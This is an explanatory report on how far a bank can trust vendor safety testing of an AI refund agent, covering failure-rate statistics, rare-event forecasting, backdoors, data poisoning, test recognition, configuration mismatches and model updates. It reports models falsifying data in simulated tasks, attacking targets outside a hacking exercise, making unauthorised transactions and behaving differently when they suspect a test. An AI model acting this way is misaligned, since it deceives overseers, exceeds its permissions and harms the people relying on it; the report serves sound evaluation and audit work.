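The same assessment gives another example of the gap between compliance and harm. CAISI tested 30 malicious requests about cyberattacks, with and without the best public jailbreak for each model, and measured how much relevant detail the responses contained. The jailbreak tended to reduce the detail in GLM-5.2's responses, so an attacker who used it to get the model to comply might have received less useful information.

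These results also become outdated quickly. According to NIST, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, less than two months after GLM-5.2, so the July assessment may not describe the model the bank's vendor now uses.

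## What a test with no failures shows

Suppose the software company fixes the weaknesses that the adversarial test exposed, and the bank's testers make 600 new attempts to get a forbidden refund. None succeeds, so the observed attack success rate is 0%. But an agent that pays out on one attempt in 1,000 would pass this test more than half the time. The bank can calculate how high the true rate might plausibly be if it knows how the testers chose their attempts.

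### The upper limit after zero failures

Assume that every attempt has the same chance p of success and that the attempts are independent. The agent resists one attempt with probability 1 − p, and all n attempts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 600 attempts the limit is 0.5%. Dividing 3 by n gives almost the same answer, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small.

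| Clean attempts | Exact upper limit | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Medical researchers call the shortcut the rule of three and use it for side effects that nobody saw in a drug's trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in medical journals to 1975 and warns that the rule can make an unseen side effect look more common than it is. The limit is the highest rate reasonably consistent with the test, and the true rate may be far lower.

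A bank that wants more certainty can replace 0.05 in the exact formula with a smaller number. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* counts this flexibility as an advantage of the formula. At 99% confidence, 600 attempts with no failures give an upper limit of 0.76%. The bank can also calculate limits for vendors that report a few failures, and these vendors may have much better evidence than one that reports none. Two failures in 2,000 attempts give a 95% upper limit of about 0.3%, while no failures in 50 attempts give a limit of 5.8%.

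The arithmetic applies to the acceptance test too. To pass, the agent had to complete 550 cases without revealing another customer's details, but its leak rate could still be as high as 0.54%. If it handles 1,000 requests a day, that could mean five leaks a day. The upper limit is higher for any small group. If only 30 of the 550 cases came from customers writing in Portuguese, the leak rate for those customers could be as high as 9.5%.

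All these limits apply only to failures that someone would have noticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a drug trial with no reported harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. If the bank's judge misses a certain kind of leak, the count for that kind will be zero however many attempts the testers make.

### When the attempts resemble each other

The attacks in a large test are usually related. To produce 600, testers might write 20 templates, such as a forged notice from the fraud department, and have software make 30 variants of each by changing names, amounts and wording. If the agent ignores one forged notice, it will probably ignore the next, so the thirtieth variant adds much less information than the first.

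Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. Let ρ be the correlation between the results of two variants of the same template, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always agree. If each result has variance v, the total of m results from one template has variance mv + m(m − 1)ρv, which is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times the variance for independent results. Dividing the number of attempts by this factor gives the effective sample size, the number of independent attempts that would be about as informative. With 30 variants per template and an assumed correlation of 0.5, the factor is 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5, so the 600 attempts are about as informative as 39 independent ones.

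| Assumed correlation | Effective sample | Upper limit, to the nearest 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 154 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 39 | 7.5% |
| 1 | 20 | 14% |

A simple model gives the same 7.5%. In it, most templates never work, and each of the others works with slightly more than half of its variants. Thirty variants would almost certainly reveal a working template, so the bank has in effect tried 20 templates and found none that works. By the zero-failure formula, up to 14% of such templates could work. Since those would work with only slightly more than half of their variants, the limit on the share of attempts that work is about 7.5%. The correction is only approximate. If templates instead ranged gradually from nearly useless to very effective, the same correlation could give a limit nearer 4%.

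The bank has to assume a value for the correlation because it can't estimate one from a test in which no attacks succeeded. Testers normally estimate it by checking whether successful attacks cluster in a few templates. The bank could use an estimate from its first adversarial test, in which some attacks worked, or get one by running the same templates against the agent with its filters off. Either estimate could be wrong for the repaired agent, so the bank should calculate the limit for several plausible correlations.

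Writing more templates helps much more than generating more variants. If the testers wrote 200 templates with three variants each, they would still make 600 attempts, but at a correlation of 0.5 the effective sample would be 300 and the limit would be 1%. If they instead kept the 20 templates and generated 300 variants of each, they would make 6,000 attempts, but the effective sample would be only about 40.

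### The Pieces Technologies claim

Verifying a very low advertised error rate requires a very large sample. Pieces Technologies (2023), a Dallas company whose AI summarises patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff, announced in August 2023 that it had generated more than 1 million summaries with a "severe hallucination rate" below 0.1%. It later advertised a rate below 1 per 100,000, a hundred times lower.

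In September 2024, Texas announced a settlement with Pieces over such claims. According to the attorney general's press release (2024), at least four major Texas hospitals were giving Pieces their patients' data in real time. The attorney general's investigation found that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety.

To support a severe error rate below 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, someone would have to check about 300,000 independent summaries and find no severe errors. At five minutes each, this would take one reviewer 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. A single severe error would raise the number of summaries needed to about 474,000.

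Pieces had produced enough summaries, more than 5.4 million by the time of the settlement, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. But only the summaries that someone checked count as tests, and the company's 2023 announcement did not say how many there were. Counting only the errors that doctors and nurses report would not be enough, because if they reported one severe error in ten, a true rate of 1 in 10,000 would look like 1 in 100,000.

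The summaries are also not independent. The first million covered about 72,000 patients, or about 14 each, and a mistake about a patient's medical history could recur in all of that patient's summaries. If the correlation between summaries of the same patient were 0.5, a reviewer who checked all 14 for each patient would need about 2.25 million clean summaries rather than 300,000.

Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its rate. In a statement reported in The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, the company said the agreement concerned only how it reported hallucination rates, under a classification of errors by severity, and did not mention the safety of its products. It accused the attorney general's office of misrepresenting the agreement in its press release, and pointed out that the industry had no common way to classify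 these errors.

The attorney general did not publish a competing error rate in the release, so the case does not establish how often the product made severe errors. The company's point about classification also counts against the company, because a rate of "severe" errors depends on what counts as severe. A narrow enough definition could make a very low rate true but nearly useless to a hospital.

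The agreement carried no financial penalty. It requires Pieces, for five years, to define any accuracy measure it advertises and disclose how it calculated it. Pieces also said in 2023 that it guaranteed its low rate by contract. Such a guarantee could help a buyer, but only if the buyer checks enough output to notice a breach.

### Sampled use and deliberate search

The 0.5% limit applies to attempts chosen the way the testers chose theirs, and a fraudster has no reason to choose that way. Suppose the agent pays any claim that cites a certain invented clause of the refund policy, and that one message in ten million would contain this clause by chance. A test of 300,000 randomly chosen messages would probably miss the error, and honest customers would almost never trigger it. A fraudster who discovers the clause can use it every time and post it online.

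Random attempts cannot rule out a message that would break the system, even if none of them succeeds. They only put an upper bound on the share of messages that work, and an attacker needs just one. The attacker's chance of success depends on how hard that message is to find, which random sampling does not measure. A language model's replies may give the attacker useful hints, for example when the agent refuses a claim and explains which document would have changed its decision.

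If the testers were searching deliberately, a clean result shows that those people, with their skills, tools and budget, found no failures. The bank could generalize beyond one team by treating each team of testers as one trial. If 20 independent teams found no failures, the zero-failure formula would give an upper limit of 14% on the share of similar teams that would find one. At $30,000 a team, this would cost the bank $600,000, and the result still wouldn't cover a fraudster who works for six months or reads about a new technique next year.

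Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deliberate search can mislead by finding failures too unusual to come up in practice, or by missing real ones because testers searched in the wrong place or stopped at a mediocre attack. The bank should therefore not infer a failure rate from a search that found nothing. A $5,000 daily ceiling on refunds limits the loss whether or not the testers have found the invented clause.

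### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

A widely used product will receive far more messages than any test contains, even if nobody attacks it. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent once the public uses a model. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, developed a way to forecast such events from a much smaller test.

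Their method starts with each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the query produces the unwanted behaviour on a single run. Two messages may both fail to get a refund on a single try, even though one would work once in 200 tries and the other once in a billion. Running each message many times can reveal the difference. The researchers then forecast three quantities.

| Quantity | Meaning for the refund agent |
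|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | The highest chance that any one message has of getting a false refund |
| Behaviour frequency | The share of messages whose chance exceeds a chosen level, such as 50% |
| Aggregate risk | The chance of at least one false refund if customers send every message once |

Total risk can be high even when no single message is dangerous, because small risks add up across many messages, just as they do across one fraudster's repeated attempts.

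To make a forecast, the researchers convert each probability p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Let S be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of unusually large or small results, suggests that for the highest scores, ln S is often roughly a straight line, aψ + b. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. For n queries, they set S to 1/n, solve for ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert this back to a probability.

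Suppose that in a test of 1,000 messages, the riskiest message has a 0.1% chance of getting a false refund and the tenth riskiest has a 0.01% chance. If p is that chance, −ln p is 9.21 for the tenth riskiest message and a quarter lower, 6.91, for the riskiest. If the other eight messages in the top ten follow the same trend, each further tenfold increase in the number of messages cuts −ln p for the riskiest message by another quarter.

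| Number of messages | Chance for the riskiest message | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |

The researchers tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries, then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast what would happen with up to 90,000 queries, or 500,000 for aggregate risk. To save money, they mostly calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence, or of a key word in it, directly from the model's word probabilities. They compared their method with a simpler one that assumes all the scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve.

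| Quantity | Average error, new method | Average error, simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Behaviour frequency | Factor of 6 to 7 | Factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | Factor of 20 | Factor of 320 |

The worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so some very large misses must have raised the average error to a factor of 50. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the share within a factor of ten was 86%. The new method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler one. An underestimate could persuade a developer to release an unsafe product.

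A smaller experiment was closer to what the bank could do with black-box access. The researchers sampled at least 100 responses to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a key word. Their predictions of the worst query's risk were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, and in 75% of cases they correctly predicted whether that query would work more than half the time. Running each of 1,000 messages 100 times, at five cents a run, would cost the bank $5,000.

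The team also tested ordinary use. It wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, as a software company might when building a product. It then asked the model multiple-choice questions with one misaligned answer, such as avoiding a shutdown. On average, the forecasts of the highest chance of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. But when no instructions in the test had pushed that chance above 50%, the errors were 14 and 18 points. So the method was less accurate, and its advantage smaller, in the cases where a developer would most need a forecast.

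The bank cannot apply this method to its 600 clean attempts. The method needs about ten messages with a measurable chance of success, and the bank ran each message only once, with no successes to measure. When fewer than ten queries produced any harmful response in 100 runs, the researchers increased the number of runs to 500. If the bank did the same and still saw no false refunds, it would have no line to fit and would have to use the zero-failure limit.

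Even with enough data, the forecast assumes that future messages will resemble the test messages and that the agent will treat both alike. It may not do so if its model can recognise a test. The forecast also assumes that the ten riskiest messages already follow the straight line. With so few points, another sample of 1,000 messages could give a noticeably different forecast. The researchers did not check forecasts for deployments more than about 1,000 times the size of the test, and they did not study attackers who adapt. They suggest repeating the forecast on live traffic, which would let the bank update it as customers' messages change.

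### Later methods

Finding very rare failures takes many repeated runs. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much a few runs can miss. They gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When each model gave a single response, always choosing its most likely next word, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each complied with 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 randomly varied responses per request, Llama complied at least once with 74% of the requests and Qwen with 64%. An automated judge scored the responses, and its mistakes accumulate over 10,000 tries, so the true figures may be lower.

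Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses by using importance sampling, which makes rare events more common and then corrects for the change. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful responses more likely, sampled from this unsafe version, and weighted each harmful response by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. For example, if 100 of 500 responses from the unsafe version are harmful and the original model is 1,000 times less likely to produce each one, the original model's estimated rate of harmful responses is 100/500 × 1/1,000, or 0.02%.

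They also found that innocent rewording could change a request's risk by several orders of magnitude. A bank should therefore treat a low estimate for one of a template's 30 variants as weak evidence about the others. The researchers could still use estimates for individual requests to forecast average and worst-case risk on untested requests, which supports the general approach of Jones and colleagues.

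Importance sampling can fail without any obvious sign. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) examines what happens when the unsafe version seldom produces a kind of failure that the original model produces. Suppose the unsafe version of a refund agent readily pays forged claims but almost never leaks addresses. Most samples would then contain no leaks, and the estimate would be too low. If a sample did include a leak, that leak would receive an enormous weight and the estimate would jump.

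In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, not the unsafe version. They pause its responses partway through, use the model's internal activity to judge which ones seem to be heading towards a failure, and give those more of the remaining budget.

Researchers also need a fair way to score these estimates. On a logarithmic scale, an estimate of zero is infinitely wrong if the true rate is one in a billion, and ordinary sampling often produces zeros. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a score that stays finite for such estimates and can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates. A bank would usually want this, since underestimating the rate of leaks would harm it more than an unnecessary round of testing.

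The bank can't run the methods of Angell or Liu and their colleagues, because both require access to the model's internal activity. The software company could run them if it runs a model with published weights on its own machines. If it rents the model from a developer, it would have to ask the developer to do it, using the refund agent's instructions and messages like those the bank receives.

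## Weaknesses that outside testing can miss

Making 60,000 attempts instead of 600 lets the bank estimate a tighter upper bound on the agent's failure rate, but only for the agent as tested. A clean result can still mislead if someone has planted a hidden trigger in the model, if the model behaves differently when it detects a test, or if the vendor sells a different configuration from the one the bank tested. More attempts of the same kind would not solve any of these problems.

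### Hidden triggers

A backdoor is a planted flaw that makes a model misbehave on particular inputs and act normally on everything else. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company is dishonest and keeps a secret key that lets it change any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. It could then sell this service to people the bank would have turned down.

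If the bank checked the model on past applications, it would find the accuracy it had paid for. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that more testing would not help, because even a tester who could query both the altered model and the unaltered original could not find an input on which they differ in any practical amount of computing time. The proof assumes that no computer can solve certain mathematical problems in a reasonable time, an assumption that digital signatures also depend on.

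The result shows what a dishonest supplier could do, but it is not evidence that any supplier has done it. It also concerns models that sort inputs into categories, so it applies more directly to the bank's loan or fraud models than to a conversational agent. Still, it means that black-box testing, however extensive, cannot always make up for a lack of trust in the supplier.

The researchers also looked for ways to disable a trigger without finding it, but each has limits. A supplier could prove that it trained the model as agreed, but this works best when the buyer chose the training method and only rented the computers. The buyer could train the model a little further, but some triggers survive that. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt a trigger if the buyer knows roughly how large the secret changes are, but too much noise makes the model useless for honest applicants.

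### Poisoned training data

An honest vendor can also sell a model with a hidden trigger. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of public web text, and outsiders can poison that data by publishing documents meant to corrupt the training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many documents this takes. The team, which included researchers from AISI and Anthropic, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. The poisoned documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase.

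One hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the text. At 0.1%, for example, poisoning the largest models would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

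The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further for a particular purpose. It taught two older models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data for the Llama model grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Without the trigger, the Llama model still refused harmful requests and did about as well on standard tests as an unpoisoned one. The bank should therefore ask whether the software company fine-tunes its agent on customers' messages, since a fraudster can write such messages.

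These experiments do not show that 250 web pages could make a refund agent pay out. The two behaviours the team planted through web-style text, producing gibberish and switching from English to German, are much simpler than misusing a payment tool. The team did not test whether such triggers survive the safety training that developers normally do before release. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language trigger. Commercial models may also be much larger than 13 billion weights.

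In any case, searching for an unknown trigger is not practical. If the trigger were eight random lowercase letters, testers would have about 209 billion possibilities to try. At five cents an attempt, that would cost more than $10 billion, even if they knew the trigger's length. The bank gets more protection from its daily refund ceiling and its limits on account access, which work whether or not a trigger exists.

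### Models that recognise a test

Language models can often distinguish tests from real use. In a 2025 study described in *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), Needham and colleagues showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts and asked which came from tests. The highest AUC, the accuracy measure used for the sepsis model, was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models recognise tests better.

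Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 transcripts, and got AUCs of 0.76 to 0.89. Given one test and one real conversation, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time. The newest OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models in the study each did better than their predecessors. The scores depend on the set-up, because a question that worked well for one model could work poorly for another, and models tended to rate conversations written by Claude as more like real use.

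A model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about it otherwise. The researchers therefore treat their scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. This assumes the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. Models' written reasoning gives more direct evidence of what they notice unprompted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. At a very high effort setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At maximum effort, Astra's figure was 50.6%. Anthropic likewise reports that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced such suspicions significantly more often than earlier models.

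A model can recognise a test without writing that it has, so counting stated suspicions probably underestimates how often this happens. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models and found signals in all of them that separated test prompts from real ones.

A good test result is harder to interpret if the model recognises that it is being tested, however many runs the result comes from. In one of Apollo's simulated tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Ten thousand runs are enough to estimate Astra's rate in that simulation at between about 0.10% and 0.27%. But Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, because Astra so often recognised tests and Apollo had only three days for the evaluation.

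### Recognising a test and acting on it

A model may note that it is probably being tested and still behave as it would have otherwise. OpenAI therefore separately counts cases where a model's reasoning about grading or monitoring seems to have changed its behaviour in a way that undermines the result. Another model judges this by reading the reasoning, and OpenAI acknowledges that this method cannot establish that the reasoning caused the change.

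OpenAI also replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff with both models. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also voiced suspicion of a test more often, in 9.6% of tasks compared with 2.8%, so it might have behaved better because it suspected a test. But it still received about 57% fewer flags on the tasks where neither model had voiced suspicion, so voiced suspicion does not explain the improvement. Suspicion that Astra did not voice still could.

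Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, if it concludes that its actions have no real consequences. AISI gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left open by accident. The model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, but in only 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI could not tell how much this affected its actions. If Astra attacked only targets it had correctly identified as fake, the 60 runs would overstate the danger. But other developers' models have mistaken real systems for simulated ones, so a model's belief that its target is fake is a poor safeguard.

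Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reports that Apollo could not rule out that Claude Sonnet 4.5's deception rates were low partly because the model recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic still considered the model safe, but called the finding an "urgent sign" that its test scenarios needed to be more realistic. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic withheld the full results of three extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because it did not trust them to represent the model's real behaviour.

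The bank's own test may contain many clues that it is a test, such as customers called "Test User 1", accounts all opened on the same day and invoices for round sums. The bank can reduce these clues by modelling its invented accounts on real ones. The software company could then show the underlying model a mixture of test and real conversations, with customers' details removed, and ask which are tests. An AUC near 0.5, which is no better than chance, would suggest that the model has few clues it can use.

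To find out whether the agent acts on the clues, the bank could send the same 300 forbidden requests twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once without. Suppose the agent pays none of the first set and nine of the second. If the requests are independent, chance alone would produce a split this uneven less than once in 200 times, so the bank should distrust its earlier clean results. Similar results from the two sets would show only that those particular clues made little difference. Running the agent silently on live requests for a month provides a further check, because the customers and their problems are real.

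### The tested product and the product on sale

A vendor can run an honest test on a system that differs from the one it sells. OpenAI showed how much one set of instructions can matter by testing its models with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to stop and ask the user for approval. The tests took place in simulated workplaces with confusing permissions and ambiguous requests.

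| Model | Unauthorised transactions without the policy | Unauthorised transactions with it | All unintended outcomes without the policy | All unintended outcomes with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% | 5.3% | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

OpenAI's users get the policy by default, but a software company that writes its own instructions might leave it out. A bank that relied on the 7.4% figure for GPT-5.6 Sol could then receive an agent about five times as likely to make unauthorised transactions in such situations. The policy made much less difference for Astra, so the bank cannot assume that a setting affects every model equally.

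Many of OpenAI's other tests measure the model without the safeguards it uses in live service. Anthropic sells a single model as both Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards on Mythos. It tests one version or the other, depending on the subject, and states which it used. Anthropic inferred from tests of the earlier Mythos 5 that Fable 5 would show a similar level of misaligned behaviour, because the underlying model is the same. That inference is reasonable for the model's own tendencies, but it is little help in judging how the extra safeguards affect a product built on Fable.

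Those safeguards can also work differently in an app and in a product built on the same model. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic's apps pass flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and notify the user, while the programming interface that software companies use blocks them by default. The filters look for dangerous requests in areas such as cybersecurity, so ordinary refund requests should rarely trigger them. But a customer might paste in a suspicious email and ask whether it is a scam. If the filters flagged that question, a bank employee testing it in the app would get an answer, but a customer using the product might not.

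Some differences are mistakes. Nineteen days after publishing the Astra system card, OpenAI revised the model's results on a set of health tests because it had run them with the wrong configuration. A bank testing a product assembled by several companies has more opportunities to make such a mistake and is less likely to notice it.

For example, the live agent might use a cheaper model from another supplier to read attached invoices. If nobody connected that model to the test copy, the main model would read the invoices instead. The live agent could then accept the first forged invoice it receives, even if the test copy had resisted 2,000 of them. Language and conversation length can create similar gaps. Anthropic warns that most conversations in its automated behaviour tests are in English, and that it has limited coverage of very long ones.

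The bank can ask the software company to export the settings of both the live agent and the test copy on the day of the test. Each record should list the model versions, instructions, tools, permissions, filters, effort settings and outside services, so that the bank can compare the two line by line. The bank should repeat this at launch, before later changes complicate the comparison.

### What further access could reveal

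Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that the bank would learn more if it, or an evaluator, could look inside the system. A system accepts so many possible inputs that testers without this access have to guess which ones matter, and they cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer that knows the test cases can also correct the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

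| Further access | What it could reveal | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model's internals | Inputs that make it fail, found by mathematical search; harmful abilities that return after a little retraining; signs that it recognises a test | Some hidden triggers |
| Training data | Poisoned or biased documents; test questions the model had already seen | A few hundred bad documents among billions; triggers planted by other means |
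| Code, settings and logs | Which model answered, which filters ran, which accounts the agent opened | Anything the software does not record |
| Staff | Shortcuts, known failures, disappointing internal tests | What employees do not know or will not disclose |

Casper and colleagues explain why it helps to examine a model's internal activity, using the example of a model that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. Testers can compare many answers and find no bias, but the next question might expose it. If researchers found that the model's internal activity did not even distinguish conservative users from liberal ones, they would have stronger evidence that it does not pander, though the methods for reading this activity are still imperfect. Even full access to a model can be insufficient. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for two simple kinds of model, a trigger can be hidden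 from any efficient search even when the buyer has the complete model and its training data.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box testing the minimum for an informative audit, because it produces evidence about the particular system, suits many kinds of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The results match how a system would behave in practice only if the vendor sells the configuration that the auditors tested and the model does not change its behaviour when it detects a test, so the paper goes too far in saying that a match is guaranteed. It leaves open when auditors need more access, so it does not really contradict Casper and colleagues.

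Some companies have resisted deeper access. While lobbying over the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as checking inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Google has a point about ordinary performance, since the bank would learn more about accuracy from 500 real refund requests than from the agent's code. The argument is much weaker for hidden triggers and mismatched settings, which testing with the same 500 requests could easily miss.

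Vendors also worry that auditors will leak trade secrets, or that a stolen model will help criminals. Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run their analyses through an interface that prevents them from copying the model. Auditors could also write tests on a mock version and have the developer run them on the real one. Or they could work in a secure room at the developer's offices, as nuclear inspectors work on site. Confidentiality agreements would make auditors liable for leaks. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, or having an AI system summarise it, though the auditors would then have to trust the summary.

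These arrangements reduce the risk but do not remove it. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor could reconstruct a model from some seemingly limited information, and that nobody has yet designed an interface that is flexible, thorough and secure enough. They also note that developers already accept a similar risk from their own employees, whom competitors regularly try to recruit.

A bank buying one refund agent is unlikely to get access to a large developer's model, and would probably have nobody who could use it. Even professional auditors could rule out serious deception only at the highest assurance level, which is not yet feasible. But the software company can easily provide its settings, its logs and an afternoon with an engineer. These would expose many differences between the tested agent and the live one, which are probably the most common of these problems in an ordinary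 purchase. If the company objects that its instructions and filters are secret, the bank's testers can offer to read them at the company's office without taking copies.

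## Detecting changes to a vendor's model after purchase

The live agent and the test copy may be identical on launch day but differ a week later because the model developer has released a new version or the software company has rewritten the agent's instructions. Even if the contract requires notice of such changes, the bank needs its own way to detect them.

### What can change

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) separates changes to a model from changes to the system around it. They observe that current rules mostly concern the model, although many changes happen elsewhere in the system. Having the developer keep serving one release of the model prevents only some changes.

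| Change | Example for the refund agent | Does a fixed version prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The developer puts a newer model behind an unchanged name | Yes |
| Compressed model | A cloud host stores the model's weights with fewer digits to save money | Only if the host has promised not to |
| Rerouted requests | A cheaper model answers some customers at busy times | Only if the host has promised not to |
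| New instructions or filters | The software company tells the agent to be more generous to upset customers | No |
| New tools or permissions | The agent gains access to a second database | No |

### Fixed versions and their limits

Some model names are aliases that the developer can point at a newer model at any time. DeepSeek moved the alias "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases over 19 months. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same alias, two months apart. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

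All nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offer dated or numbered versions, but only two publish a central list of which model each alias currently refers to. Anthropic says that since its 4.6 generation, even a name without a date refers to a single model whose weights and configuration it does not update. The bank should ask the software company for the exact model name it uses and check whether that name could later refer to a different model.

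Even if a vendor promises not to update a model, faults can still change its behavior. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in 2025, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's responses for weeks before anyone detected them, and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The same version of an OpenAI model can also behave differently on Microsoft's Azure than on OpenAI's own service, because Azure adds a content filter by default that OpenAI's service lacks.

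Researchers have also reported unexplained changes in models whose names stayed the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a dated version of GPT-4o to study how an evaluator's preferences influence AI agents. The effect appeared in all eight runs in May 2026 and in none of eight identical runs in June. The researchers call an unannounced model update the only plausible explanation, but a change in the software that serves the model might also explain the difference.

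### How long vendors keep old versions

A fixed version of a model works only until the vendor retires it. According to *Model deprecations*, Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. It announced on November 23, 2026 that Claude Opus 4.5 would stop working on January 22, 2027, 60 days later. In an older copy of *Model Deprecations*, a 60-day period was an exception for the little-used Claude 1 models. New models get a longer guarantee at first, and Anthropic will not retire Claude Fable 5.2 before November 9, 2027, a year after its release.

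OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and at least three before retiring specialised variants, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timetable. It may retire preview models with only about two weeks' notice. GPT-4.1 appears to be an ordinary, generally available model, yet OpenAI announced on October 14, 2026 that it would shut the model down three months later.

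Cloud hosts can set their own dates for retiring models, so the dates that matter to the bank are those of the host its software company uses. DigitalOcean, a smaller host, gives 14 days' notice, though it may adjust this for models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Amazon's Bedrock service listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic retired it from its own service.

Sixty days is a tight schedule for a refund agent. If the software company needs 30 days to adapt the agent to a new model, the bank has 30 left. That is enough for a ten-day adversarial test, but not for repairs and a month of silent running as well. The bank can gain time by asking the software company to start moving to a new model before the old one has a retirement date.

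### A statistical check for change

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual trial in which database code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security test the next. The researchers suspected an unannounced change in infrastructure, but chance variation in the model's output could also explain the difference. One answer from each day is not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

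*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) shows how to detect changes to a model using many of its answers. The bank could apply this method to its agent.

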